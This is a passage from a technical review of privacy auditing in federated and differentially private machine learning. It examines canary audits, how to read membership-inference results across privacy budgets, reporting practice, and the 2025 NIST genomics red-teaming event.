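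The higher figure depends on stronger assumptions. The evaluator needs white-box access, the canary's gradient must reach the clipping threshold at every step, and the other records must not push the model in the canary's direction. Agrawal and colleagues constructed canaries that meet the second condition and checked the third in experiments.

### CANIFE

Federated learning makes audits harder because the evaluator may not see the clients' data and cannot easily repeat the training. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) measures privacy in individual rounds instead. Its attacker is a client that follows the training procedure but can choose its own data, and sees only the noisy total of all updates.

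The attacker designs a record z whose effect on that total is as easy to recognise as possible. Let g(z) be the gradient on the record, C the clipping threshold, and uᵢ the updates of simulated clients that the attacker creates from public data. The attacker adjusts z to minimise

Σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, g(z)⟩² + max(C − ‖g(z)‖, 0)²

The first term is small if the canary pushes the model in a direction that no other client does. The second is zero once the norm of the canary's gradient reaches the clipping threshold. Designing a canary took at most ten minutes on a laptop.

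The evaluator then pauses training and runs 100 trial rounds on the frozen model, each with different clients, including the canary in about half. The attacker's score for each round is the dot product of the noisy total and the canary's update, which averages about zero without the canary and C² with it. The error rates in detecting the canary from this score give an ε for one round. To estimate the total ε, Maddock and colleagues calculate how much noise would produce the one-round ε and apply standard accounting to all the rounds until the next test.

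The single-round estimates were four to five times lower than the theoretical values. For a model trained on celebrity photographs, the proven ε was 50 and the estimated total ε was about 6.

These figures are estimates of ε, not lower bounds on it. With 100 trial rounds, 50 of each kind, the estimate for one round cannot exceed 3.89, however much the model leaks, which biases it downward. With 95% confidence limits on both rates, the largest ε those rounds could prove is about 2.8. There is also an upward bias, because Maddock and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest ε on the same trials.

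### Random canary clients

Andrew and colleagues' one-shot method needs neither the canary design nor the trial rounds. It adds canary clients that return a random update, scaled to the clipping threshold, whenever they take part. In a model with millions of parameters, two random directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so the canaries hardly interfere with one another or with real clients.

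After training, the evaluator measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's update and the final model. For a canary that was not used in training, the cosine follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/d, where d is the number of parameters, so the evaluator can calculate this curve without training another model. The evaluator then fits a second bell curve to the cosines of the canaries that were used, and calculates ε from the difference between the two curves.

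Andrew and colleagues proved that for a single release with Gaussian noise, the estimate approaches the true ε as d grows. They also checked this in simulations at the three noise levels from the earlier Gaussian example. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of 50 estimates.

| σ | True ε | Estimate with 10,000 parameters and 100 canaries | Estimate with 1 million parameters and 1,000 canaries |
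|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.41 | 0.99 ± 0.14 |
| 1.54 | 3 | 3.00 ± 0.46 | 2.96 ± 0.15 |
| 0.54 | 10 | 9.89 ± 0.71 | 10.0 ± 0.23 |

They then trained a model to predict the next word in posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Each of 341,000 clients took part in one of 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canary clients reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. To model an attacker who sees every round's combined update, they compared each canary's highest cosine in any round with the highest cosines of 1,000 canaries that never took part.

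| Proven ε | Estimate, all updates visible | Estimate, only final model visible | 95% lower bound, only final model visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 45,800 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

At a proven ε of 100, hiding the intermediate updates so that an attacker saw only the final model lowered the estimated ε from 89 to 1.18. The estimate rose sharply when the same canary took part several times.

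The estimate of 382 exceeds the proven upper bound of 300, so the method can overestimate. The method can also underestimate the worst case because it describes only this attack. Andrew and colleagues warn that the estimate is not a formal bound on leakage. They also calculated proper lower bounds, but with 1,000 canaries these could not exceed about 6.24.

In a comparison on images of clothing with a proven ε of 34.5, CANIFE estimated ε at 0.88 and the one-shot method estimated it at 6.8. A separate attack with random canaries gave a lower bound of 1.82, so CANIFE's estimate was too low for the training procedure. But CANIFE assumes a weaker attacker, who can choose data but not send an arbitrary update. The one-shot estimate lies between 1.82 and 34.5, a range too wide to show whether it is accurate.

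### A user-level audit of Private Evolution

Private Evolution creates synthetic data in a federated setting without training a model on private records. A server sends out a bank of candidate texts, each user's device votes for those closest to the user's own records, and the server releases the vote counts with added noise. The most popular candidates guide the next batch. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) tested whether a server that planted 64 texts among the 8,192 candidates could detect that a certain user took part.

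The theoretical ε was 1.695 per user for one round, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacks used thresholds set on separate data and were run a million times with each canary user in the pool and a million times without. The 5% chance of error allowed for each type of attack was split evenly among five canaries, giving 1% each, and then among four confidence limits, giving 0.25% per limit. The table shows the highest bound among the five canaries.

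| Attack | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, no planted texts | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, best planted paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Artificial user with random strings, best planted strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

A bound of 1.11 means that the TPR was at least about three times the FPR. Because a user in the pool takes part in only 10% of rounds, the attacker must flag rounds in which the user took part about 21 times as often as other rounds to triple the overall rate. With an FPR of 0.1%, for example, a TPR of 0.3% would be enough for this bound, although balanced accuracy would be only 50.1%. An attack success rate close to that of random guessing can therefore prove a substantial ε if the test is large enough.

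### Safety margin or undiscovered attack

A measured ε can fall far below the proven one because the accounting is loose, as with basic composition. The true ε is then lower than the stated one, and the difference is a real safety margin. Loose accounting is unlikely to explain most of the gap for DP-SGD, since Steinke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard analysis is tight for the attacker it assumes.

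The margin can also be real because an attacker sees less than the proof assumes. On Stack Overflow, the proof assumed that the attacker saw every update and knew which round a client took part in. Andrew and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume an attacker sees only the final model when a company trains in its own data centre, or when secure hardware hides the intermediate models from clients. That assumption would not be realistic for the six hospitals if each receives the shared model every round.

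Alternatively, a better attack or a better analysis may reveal more. On the CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8, better statistics alone raised the audit's lower bound from 3.3 to 6.7. Nearly three quarters of the original gap therefore came from a weak audit and was not a safety margin.

Andrew and colleagues compare trust in their estimate to trust in SHA-3, a cryptographic function that no one has proved secure but experts have failed to break for years. They invite researchers to look for attacks that succeed where their estimate is low. The comparison is reasonable as a goal, but a particular federated model is unlikely to receive that much scrutiny. Its developer also can't recall copies of the model if someone finds a better attack later. A measured ε is useful for comparing training methods and finding mistakes, but using it to justify adding less noise is risky.

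Official guidance also gives attack tests a limited role. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) concentrates on the guarantee itself, including the size of ε, the unit protected and possible implementation faults. The European Data Protection Board, in Opinion 28/2024, considers when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. It accepts tests against membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction as evidence, but says that passing them shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

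## Reading attack success across a range of budgets

In a budget sweep, researchers train a model at several values of ε, attack each version and compare the scores. The theoretical limit on an attack's success must fall as ε falls, but the measured score may not, because it comes from one attack on a few trained models. As ε falls, the score may stay flat at chance, fall steadily, drop suddenly or go up and down, and any of these patterns can have causes other than the noise added for privacy.

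### What else changes with epsilon

A developer can lower ε by adding more noise, training for fewer steps or using a smaller share of the data at each step. Training for fewer steps also reduces overfitting, which may by itself weaken an attack. Even if only the noise changes, models at different budgets will differ in accuracy, and a model leaks little if it has learned little from its training data. Researchers also retune the learning rate, the clipping threshold or the architecture to suit the noise. The comparison with a model trained without differential privacy is often the least controlled, because that model usually lacks clipping as well as noise.

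The clipping method can determine whether a model learns at all. Jayaraman and Evans trained a simple image classifier with two kinds of clipping. None of the private models learned anything useful when they clipped the gradient of a whole batch, but when they clipped each record's gradient separately, a model with ε = 100 was almost as accurate as one without privacy. An attack on the batch-clipped models would fail at every budget, so a table of attack scores alone would make them look extremely well protected.

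### A steady fall

Jayaraman and Evans ran a sweep that can serve as a baseline for later ones. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and kept δ, the clipping threshold, the learning rate and the batch size fixed. They used two datasets, CIFAR-100 and a set of shopping records, and two kinds of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. They trained each model five times and reported standard errors. The attacker received 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and they scored the attack by its advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

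The neural network was far easier to attack than logistic regression. Without differential privacy, the network classified every CIFAR-100 training image correctly but only 16.8% of new ones. Logistic regression, which has much less capacity to memorise, scored 22.5% and 15.5%. The table shows the attacker's advantage on CIFAR-100 at the loosest budget. Jayaraman and Evans calculated ε in four ways, of which basic composition is the simplest and Rényi accounting the tightest. The figures without differential privacy were calculated from the numbers of members and false accusations they reported.

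| Attack and training | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues, ε = 1,000 by basic composition | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| Shokri and colleagues, ε = 1,000 by Rényi accounting | 0.080 | 0.277 |
| Yeom and colleagues, ε = 1,000 by Rényi accounting | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Yeom and colleagues, no differential privacy | about 0.11 | about 0.72 |

The advantage fell as ε fell. For logistic regression with basic composition, it was close to zero at ε = 10 and below. But those models were no better than random guessing at classifying images, so they had learned nothing for the attack to detect. The same problem affects the lowest number in the table, 0.034, which comes from a neural network that had learned nothing useful even at ε = 1,000.

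Yeom and colleagues' attribute attack followed the same pattern. For logistic regression with basic composition, the advantage was 0.005 at ε = 10, with a standard error of 0.007, and 0.093 at ε = 1,000. Because this score is an advantage, it should largely exclude what the attacker could guess about anyone from general statistics. But it is a poor measure of harm, because neither dataset had a field marked as private. Jayaraman and Evans instead averaged over five fields chosen at random, and in CIFAR-100 each field was one of 50 numbers summarising an image.

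Jayaraman and Evans counted the records that the loss attack labelled as members in all five training runs at ε = 1,000 with Rényi accounting. For the neural network on CIFAR-100, 2,386 of these records, or 82%, were members, a risk that the averages did not show. For logistic regression, precision stayed only slightly above 50%, because the attack kept choosing much the same records whether or not they were members. A hospital group that retrains its model every month and releases each version may therefore expose more than the score for any one version suggests.

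### One model with several budgets

Jayaraman and Evans found the most leakage under Rényi accounting at any given ε. This looks odd, because researchers developed Rényi accounting to give stronger guarantees. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) explained the result in *That which we call private* by sorting the models by noise instead of ε. They repeated part of the experiment, using logistic regression on the shopping records, and calculated ε for each noise level in three ways. Advanced composition is an older method that uses the fact that the privacy losses of many steps rarely all reach their maximum together.

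| Noise, as a multiple of the clipping threshold | ε, Rényi accounting | ε, advanced composition | ε, basic composition | TPR at 5% FPR | Training accuracy relative to no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 4.07 | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 13.76 | 0.5 | 4.23 | 51.2 | 5.3% | 7% |
| 6.99 | 1 | 12.3 | 125 | 5.6% | 14% |
| 1.06 | 10 | 37,722 | 8,421 | 7.8% | 71% |
| 0.44 | 100 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 44,770 | 8.9% | 92% |

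Within each row, the training and the leakage are the same, and only the accounting method differs. For the third row, a paper could truthfully report an ε of 1, 12.3 or 125. But a developer who fixes ε first and then calculates the noise will add far less of it under Rényi accounting, and the resulting model will leak more.

Jayaraman and Evans make the same point in their published paper, and thank Erlingsson and two of his co-authors for their help. The two groups differ only in emphasis. Jayaraman and Evans warn developers that switching to tighter accounting at the same ε makes attacks more successful, while Erlingsson and colleagues warn readers not to treat ε as a measure of real privacy. Both warnings are correct. They imply that curves from two papers belong on one graph only if both papers used the same accounting, and that even then the noise level is a safer guide to what happened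 in training.

The last row also shows that a low attack score reveals little about the true ε. The proven value is 100, but a TPR of 8.9% at an FPR of 5% is compatible with any ε above about 0.6, even before allowing for sampling error.

### Why a large budget can still weaken an attack

At ε = 1,000 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, yet the loss attack's advantage against the neural network was 0.40 instead of about 0.72. Jayaraman and Evans also cite earlier work in which noise at ε = 1 billion stopped attacks designed to find memorised training data. Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD with a budget in the thousands leaked less than defences built specifically to stop attacks.

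Part of the explanation is that ε is calculated for an attacker who knows far more than most real ones do. Suppose the hospitals publish their count of patients with the genetic variant, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 36. An insurer who knows every record except one carrier's can tell with 99.4% accuracy whether that patient is in the data. Now suppose the insurer knows only that there are about 1,000 other patients and that 30% of such people carry the variant. The number of other carriers is uncertain by about 14 or 15, which hides the patient almost completely, and the insurer is right 51.4% of the time. The added noise contributes almost nothing to this protection. If the other records leak, the insurer's accuracy rises to 99.4%, even though the hospitals have changed nothing.

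Clipping and noise also tend to reduce the overfitting that a loss attack exploits. Clipping limits each record's influence, and noise disturbs the fine adjustments a network makes when it memorises individual records. The calculation of ε does not account for this reduction in overfitting, because it has to hold for any data and any attack. It also usually includes what every training step reveals, while many attackers see only the finished model.

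A low score at a large budget can therefore reflect a real reduction in risk from the attack tested. That result does not apply to an attacker who knows more, sees more or has a better method.

### Flat at chance

If an attack scores 50% at every budget, the first thing to check is its score without noise. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-100 without differential privacy, only 56% of the records that the loss attack labeled as members were members. Because the attack barely worked even without noise, Jayaraman and Evans did not credit the noise for the low leakage of their private models.

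*Evaluating Differential Privacy Mechanisms in Machine Learning* reports a flat attack curve for federated learning. The researchers built a synthetic dataset from census fields, mobility statistics and descriptions of web images, then trained models on it with DP-SGD at several budgets. Model accuracy rose with ε, while the accuracy of membership attacks stayed close to random guessing, and the researchers conclude that the defence is strong. The rise in model accuracy makes it unlikely that every model learned nothing, but the flat attack score would support their conclusion only if the same attack succeeded against a model trained without noise. Otherwise, models may memorise little about individuals from this data even without noise, or the attack may have been too weak to detect memorisation.

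A single score at chance is even harder to interpret. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) describes a system in which clients never train a model on their own images.

1. Each client runs its images through a public encoder, which turns each one into a short list of numbers.
2. For each class of image, the client adds up these lists and a second set of figures describing how the numbers vary together. It sends only the totals, under secure aggregation.
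3. The server adds Gaussian noise to the combined totals and uses them to generate artificial images.
4. The server trains a classifier on the artificial images.

At Hoefler and colleagues' default budget of ε = 10, a membership attack had an AUC of 0.501. They attribute this to the design, in which an image's influence has to survive averaging with hundreds of others, the noise, random sampling and decoding. The classifier was still about 62% accurate on a ten-class image set, compared with about 65% without privacy and about 25% at ε = 1. But the comparison across budgets measured only the classifier's accuracy, and the attack score covers a single setting. Running the same attack on a version without noise would show how much of the protection comes from the averaging.

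Their formulas give a rough estimate of how well a stronger attacker could do with the noisy totals. At ε = 10, the AUC could reach about 0.86 in the worst case, in which the attacker knows all the other images and has to tell which of two very different images the data contain. Most images are much safer, because Hoefler and colleagues set the clipping limit at about three times the typical length of an encoded image, which makes the noise large enough to hide images far more extreme than most. For two typical, unrelated images, the same calculation gives an AUC of at most about 0.58.

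An average close to 0.5 is therefore plausible, probably in part because of the design. The average would be the wrong score for judging the risk to an image that the encoder places far from the rest. The guarantee is also narrower than its ε suggests, because it covers only replacing an image with another of the same class and does not hide how many images each class contains. If the classes were diagnoses, revealing these counts could matter more than revealing the images.

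### A sudden drop

The attacks by Tran and colleagues succeeded up to 61% of the time without differential privacy, but their success rate fell to chance at ε = 9 and stayed there at stricter budgets. This experiment rules out several explanations that a flat curve leaves open, because the attacks worked on the unprotected model, the results are averages over five random seeds, and the private models still learned their tasks. Average accuracy fell only from 89.5% without differential privacy to 87.1% at ε = 9 and 85.2% at ε = 3.

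But the models differed in more than noise. Tran and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 for the models without privacy and 0.5 for the private ones, and they list a clipping threshold only for the private ones. Either difference could affect how much a model memorises. Training a model with the higher learning rate and clipping but no noise would separate the effect of noise from that of the other two changes. If attack success on that model also fell to 0.5, noise would explain little of the drop.

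The attacks may also have been poorly calibrated. The loss attack takes its threshold from a shadow model, and if that model trained without noise, its typical loss would be too low for a noisy target. The attack's ROC curve at ε = 9 suggests that the threshold missed some remaining signal. If the Gaussian curve fits this training, the highest possible balanced accuracy is about 82% at ε = 9 and 64% at ε = 3, which leaves room for a better attack at both budgets.

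The stated budgets may be too low. The privacy proof multiplies the chance that the server picks a client by the chance that the client draws a given record in one batch. But the algorithm lets a client draw several batches per round, which gives the record several chances to be drawn. If the experiments used more than one batch per round, the true ε would be higher than the calculated value.

Finally, a drop in attack success looks sudden when no budgets were tested in between. Tran and colleagues tested nothing between ε = 9 and no privacy, and Jayaraman and Evans found that their neural network on CIFAR-100 learned anything useful, and leaked significantly, only at budgets above 100. A sweep from 3 to 9 can fall entirely within the flat part of a curve that rises steadily at higher budgets. Adding budgets of 30, 100 and 1,000 would show where the leakage begins, even if nobody would deploy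 a model with such weak guarantees.

### Up and down

The loss attack on the counselling chatbot MindChat had its lowest AUC (0.7186) at ε = 3 and a slightly higher AUC (0.7245) at the stricter budget of ε = 1. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* concludes that ε = 3 gives the strongest protection overall and that stricter budgets may weaken it slightly.

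The differences are too small to support this ranking. The members came from two sets of 100 counselling sessions and the non-members from two others. If each session counts as one record, an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.025, four times the gap between ε = 1 and ε = 3. Testing the same sessions at every budget makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper reports only one score per attack and budget, without error ranges, and another training run could change the order. However, if the noise had no effect, the four budgets would fall in the expected order by chance only one time in 24.

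All three attacks had their lowest AUC among the private models at ε = 3. They targeted the same models and used related signals, so one training run that happened to produce less memorisation could have lowered all three scores. The paper nevertheless treats the broad agreement between attacks as evidence that the protection is stable.

It is more surprising that the noise made so little difference at any budget. The attacks were clearly strong enough to detect something. The loss attack scored close to chance early in training and improved as training continued, so the model had learned from the sessions. This improvement also makes it less likely that the attack was mainly detecting a difference between the two groups of sessions, which came from the same theme.

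The budgets are a more likely source of the problem. The paper's noise formula omits the number of rounds, so the stated ε appears to cover only one round. If the two clients trained for the 100 rounds given in the general settings, and an observer saw every update, a stated budget of 1 would total about 10 and a budget of 7 about 165. An AUC of 0.72 would be within the limit for both totals.

This may not be the whole explanation. At ε = 1, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 on every trained parameter, while clipping limits each client's entire update to a length of 1. With a million parameters, the noise would have a length of about 4,800 and should overwhelm anything the clients had learned. Yet the paper reports no significant loss of performance, which suggests that the clients added much less noise than the formula requires. If so, the ε values do not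 describe the models that the researchers attacked. Reporting the measured size of the noise and the size of the updates would settle the question.

### What a table of attack results must state

Gomez and colleagues, in a paper that first circulated as *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, consider the full trade-off curve ideal for reporting a guarantee but impractical. They propose reporting μ instead, after checking how closely the Gaussian curve fits the exact one. If the mismatch, by their measure, is below 0.01, μ overstates an attacker's maximum advantage by at most two percentage points. If the fit is poor, they recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of points from the exact curve, in addition to ε and δ.

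*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that no absolute rule determines δ, so a developer who reports a single ε can also choose the δ that makes it look smaller. The paper notes that a full curve is harder to interpret and compare than one number.

One alternative it mentions is to report the highest possible TPR at a few chosen FPRs. This suits attack results particularly well because the limit can be compared directly with the TPR that the attack achieved. With μ = 1, for example, no attack can exceed a TPR of 1.8% at an FPR of 0.1%, or 9.2% at an FPR of 1%. A measured TPR of 1.5% at an FPR of 0.1% would then be close to the limit, although it looks small on its own.

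The guarantee is only part of what readers need. The experts consulted for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label differential privacy guarantees, named nine kinds of essential information. Besides ε and δ, these include the unit of privacy, the mechanism and its settings, who applies it, the usefulness of the output and any empirical privacy measurements. For attack scores across a range of budgets, the table or its caption should state:

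- **The budget:** ε and δ for the whole of training, the accounting method, and preferably μ or the limit on the score reported.
- **What it protects:** a record or a client, whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or replacing one, and which observers the guarantee covers.
- **The training:** the noise level, clipping threshold, number of steps and learning rate at each budget, with the model's accuracy beside each attack score.
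- **The attack:** what the attacker sees and knows, how the evaluator chose the threshold, and whether the attack was retuned for each noise level.
- **The score:** its exact definition, its chance level, how many members and non-members there were, and how the evaluator selected them. Attribute attacks also need an imputation baseline and results for non-members.
- **The controls:** the same attack on a model with no privacy, and on one with clipping but no noise.
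- **The uncertainty:** the number of separate training runs and an error range for every score.

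## A worked case: the 2025 NIST genomics red-teaming event

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited the public to attack federated models trained on genetic data. Two accounts of the results seem to disagree. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports that the event's top-scoring membership attack did steadily worse as the privacy budget tightened. NIST (2026) reported in a webinar that the budget made little difference to the most successful attacks.

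### The test

NIST (2025) tested how well differential privacy protects genetic data when the central server is untrusted, using soybean plants in place of people. Each record held 125,767 gene variants, and the model predicted which of four colours a plant's seed coat would be. Four clients held the training records, some with about 50 plants and others with about 200. NIST grouped the plants by genetic similarity before dividing them so that the clients' data would differ a little, as hospitals' data do.

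Each client's model came in three versions: one without noise and two with noise, at ε = 200 and ε = 10, both with δ = 10⁻⁵. Attackers could query every client's model. For each client they also received a "relevant" list, which mixed members with non-members, and an "external" list of plants that no client had trained on. They had to assign each of 73 challenge records to one of the four clients or to none.

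NIST gave every team the membership list for Client 4 as practice material. Teams could submit up to three entries for each leaderboard update, and only the best one counted. They saw their total accuracy at each privacy level, with no breakdown by client.

### The stacking attack

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) needs many shadow models, and no attacker here had enough records to train them. De Carvalho Bertoli instead used stacking, which combines many weak signals.

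1. For each client, the attacker trains seven standard classifiers on the model's outputs. They learn to separate the relevant list from the external list, as if every relevant record were a member. For Client 4 this is wrong for 10 of the 23 relevant records.
2. The seven classifiers' scores and the model's loss give eight numbers per record. A further classifier learns from Client 4, whose members the attacker knows, how to turn these numbers into a probability of membership.
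3. The attacker adjusts this last classifier to each of the other three clients, using their external lists.
4. A challenge record goes to the client with the highest probability, provided that this probability is above the 55th percentile for that client and at least 1.5 times the average over the three clients. Otherwise the answer is "none".

During the event, the attacker decided step 4 by looking at plots of the probabilities. The numerical rule came later, so running it may not reproduce the leaderboard scores exactly.

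### Where the 26% comes from

The attack got 39 of the 73 records right without noise, 28 at ε = 200 and 18 at ε = 10. De Carvalho Bertoli compares these scores with a random-assignment level of about 26% but does not derive that figure.

Guessing at random among five possible answers is right 20% of the time. An attacker could plausibly do better in two ways. The first is to rule out Client 4, whose labelled data consist of 23 relevant, 20 external and 73 challenge records (116 in all) and contain 13 members. All 13 are on the relevant list, so none of the challenge records can belong to Client 4. That leaves four answers, and guessing at random among them is right 25% of the time.

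The second route starts from the scores. A score of 26.03%, or 19 records out of 73, appears five times among the 21 scores of the seven other entries in the results table. An entry that gave the same answer for every record would get this score if that answer were correct for 19 of them. The published totals do not show how many records belong to each client, so neither explanation is certain. If one answer were correct for more than 19 records, the proper chance level would be higher still.

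Counting only a team's best entry also raises the score expected from random guessing. The best of three random entries averages about 29% correct with four possible answers and about 24% with five. At ε = 200, the runner-up scored 28.8%, no better than the four-answer average.

The other seven entries, one of them also by de Carvalho Bertoli, averaged 20.5% without noise, 20.0% at ε = 200 and 20.4% at ε = 10. As a group, they showed no sign of detecting membership, even in the unprotected models. *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) gave an interim result from the organisers that most teams could re-identify 20–30% of records, even for models with differential privacy, but guessing would achieve most of that range.

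### How far the score fell

De Carvalho Bertoli describes the fall from 53.4% to 24.7% as a reduction of 53.8%. The arithmetic is right, but an attack that fell exactly to a chance level of 26% would show a reduction of only 51%, so percentage points above chance are easier to interpret.

| Training | Correct, of 73 | Accuracy | Points above 26% chance | Points above 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
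| No noise | 39 | 53.4% | 27.4 | 33.4 |
| ε = 200 | 28 | 38.4% | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| ε = 10 | 18 | 24.7% | −1.4 | 4.7 |

The attack's advantage over the 26% level fell by more than half at ε = 200 and disappeared at ε = 10. At ε = 10, the attack still scored slightly above the 20% level, but chance could easily produce 18 correct answers.

The score at ε = 200 is harder to explain by chance. If a random guess is right a quarter of the time, a single entry of random guesses would get 28 or more records right less than 1% of the time, and the best of three such entries would do so about 2.5% of the time.

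It is less clear whether noise at ε = 200 weakened the attack. Treating the two sets of 73 answers as independent samples gives a z-score of about 1.8 for the fall from 39 to 28, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The fall from 28 to 18 has about the same z-score. Only the fall from 39 to 18 is clearly larger than chance would explain, with a z-score of 3.6.

The description of the data suggests that the same 73 records were used at every budget. If so, a test should not assume independence and should instead compare how many records the attack got right in one version and wrong in the other. The totals alone allow any z from 1.3, if the two sets of correct answers hardly overlapped, to 3.3, if every record the attack got right at ε = 200 was also right without noise. None of these tests accounts for random variation in training, because each client had only one model per budget.

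The paper's significance tests compare the stacking attack with the best other entry at the same budget. The attack's lead was significant without noise (z = 2.84) but not at ε = 200, where the paper gives z = 1.44 and the published scores give about 1.2. De Carvalho Bertoli takes the second result as validation of the defence, but the lead depends on the rival as well as on the noise, so the tests don't directly measure either model's privacy.

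The private models also differed from the models without noise in their normalisation, gradient clipping and optimiser, any of which could affect how much a model memorises. The models without noise used batch normalisation, which rescales each record's signals using the other records in its batch. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately, so the private models used layer normalisation, which uses only one record at a time. They were trained with plain SGD instead of Adamax. The models at ε = 200 and ε = 10 shared the same design, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the noise.

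### The evidence from Client 4

Total accuracy is a poor measure of confident identifications, so de Carvalho Bertoli also examined Client 4, the only client whose members are known. The stacking attack had a cross-validated accuracy of 90.8% on its records. Always answering "non-member" would be right 88.8% of the time, because 103 of the 116 records are non-members, so the 90.8% should not be read as a far stronger result than the 53.4%.

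An even simpler rule, calling every relevant record a member and every other record a non-member, does better. It is right for 106 of the 116 records (91.4%), since all 13 members are on the relevant list. The attack could have learned something close to this rule by accident. Its seven base classifiers trained on the relevant and external lists, and a classifier often gives higher scores to records labelled "member" in its training data. Unless the attacker retrained the base classifiers for each round of cross-validation, their scores could reveal which list a record came from. The paper describes cross-validation only for the final classifier.

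The same concern affects the attack's TPR at a low FPR. With 103 non-members, an FPR of at most 1% allows one false positive, and at most 3% allows three. The comparison attack is a simplified LiRA that measures each record's loss against the losses on the external list.

| Members found, of 13 | Stacking, FPR ≤ 1% | Stacking, FPR ≤ 3% | Simplified LiRA, FPR ≤ 1% | Simplified LiRA, FPR ≤ 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
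| No noise | 6 (46%) | 13 (100%) | 12 (92%) | 13 (100%) |
| ε = 200 | 4 (31%) | 5 (38%) | 0 | 1 (8%) |
| ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without noise, the leak was severe. Both attacks found every member with at most three false positives, and simplified LiRA did so without training on the relevant list.

The result at ε = 200 is the paper's main evidence that a loose budget leaves a leak that simpler attacks miss. It rests on only four or five plants, and a 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 13 runs from 9% to 61%. Someone who knew only which records were on the relevant list, and ranked them in random order above all the others, would on average find 18% of the members with one false accusation and 36% with three. The measured 31% and 38% are not far above this. The zeros at ε = 10 are evidence against explaining the result by the lists, since the lists were the same there, unless the noisier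 model's outputs were too uniform for the base classifiers to tell records apart. Retraining the base classifiers within each fold would settle whether the lists explain the result.

The zeros are weak evidence of safety, because finding none of 13 members is compatible with a true TPR of up to about 25%. If the Gaussian curve fits this training, the guarantee at ε = 10 would allow a TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%, and a balanced accuracy of 84%. The guarantee at ε = 200 rules out practically nothing.

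### NIST's own results

NIST was more pessimistic about the noise. The models with no noise, ε = 200 and ε = 10 differed greatly in task performance, but the most successful membership attacks worked about equally well against all three. The best attack on the most exposed client had a success rate of 80%.

The organisers had seen signs of this while preparing the event. They chose budgets at which every client's model, except the smallest client's, was at least 70% accurate on its own training data. This required an ε of at least 5 for the easiest soybean tasks and at least 20 for a second dataset, on dog breeds. When they lowered ε further, they "lost utility before we gained privacy": membership attacks still worked on models that had completely failed at their task.

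That seems to contradict the usual expectation that a model can't leak anything if it has learned nothing. One possible reason is that a network with very many inputs and only 50 training records can retain traces of individual records without learning anything that helps it classify plants. NIST attributes the wider problem to the shape of genetic data. Differential privacy works best with many people and few columns, whereas a hospital may have 50 or 100 patients with a given condition and millions of genetic columns for each. NIST recommends finding a much more compact representation of the genes before adding noise.

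De Carvalho Bertoli also measured usefulness in a separate simulation, with 50 rounds of federated training and the plants divided evenly. Accuracy on held-out plants was around 93% without noise, 80–85% at ε = 200, and between 16% and 47% at ε = 10, depending on how long clients trained in each round. NIST's 70% threshold concerned training data, on which an overfitted model looks better. The paper concludes that a developer must choose between a model that leaks and one that doesn't learn. But neither the event nor the simulation included a budget between 10 and 200 on the soybean data, so a useful compromise may exist in that range.

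### How both accounts could be right

The choice of attacks doesn't by itself explain the difference in results. De Carvalho Bertoli followed one attack across the budgets, while NIST looked at the best attacks, but the highest total score at each budget in de Carvalho Bertoli's table still falls, from 53.4% to 38.4% and then to 27.4%.

The difference between one client and all clients explains more. Suppose 15 of the 73 challenge records belong to the most exposed client, and an attack always finds 12 of them (80%). Noise could reduce the correct answers about the other 58 records from 27 to 8, and so reduce the attack's total from 39 to 20. Most clients would then be protected, but the most exposed one would be no safer than before. Mitchell lists whether protection differs between clients as one of the questions the event was meant to answer.

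The 80% may be the share of that client's records that the attack found, which is a true-positive rate. In that case, an entry that assigned all 73 records to that client would score 100%. The text of NIST's slides includes neither a false-positive rate nor the number of records behind the figure. If the figure were 12 out of 15, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from 52% to 96%. Picking the best result among several teams and clients also biases the figure upward.

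Some successful attacks may not have relied on the models. According to Mitchell, a team from the research organisation MITRE reasoned that soybeans from the same region would have similar genomes, compressed the genetic data, and trained classifiers on the relevant and external lists. Because NIST had grouped similar plants together, such an attack could be used to match a plant to its client from its genes, and would succeed equally often at every ε. If the most successful attacks worked partly in this way, that would explain both the flat curve NIST describes and why attacks kept working on models that had learned nothing. A blind attack, which makes no use of the models, would show how much of the 80% this accounts for.

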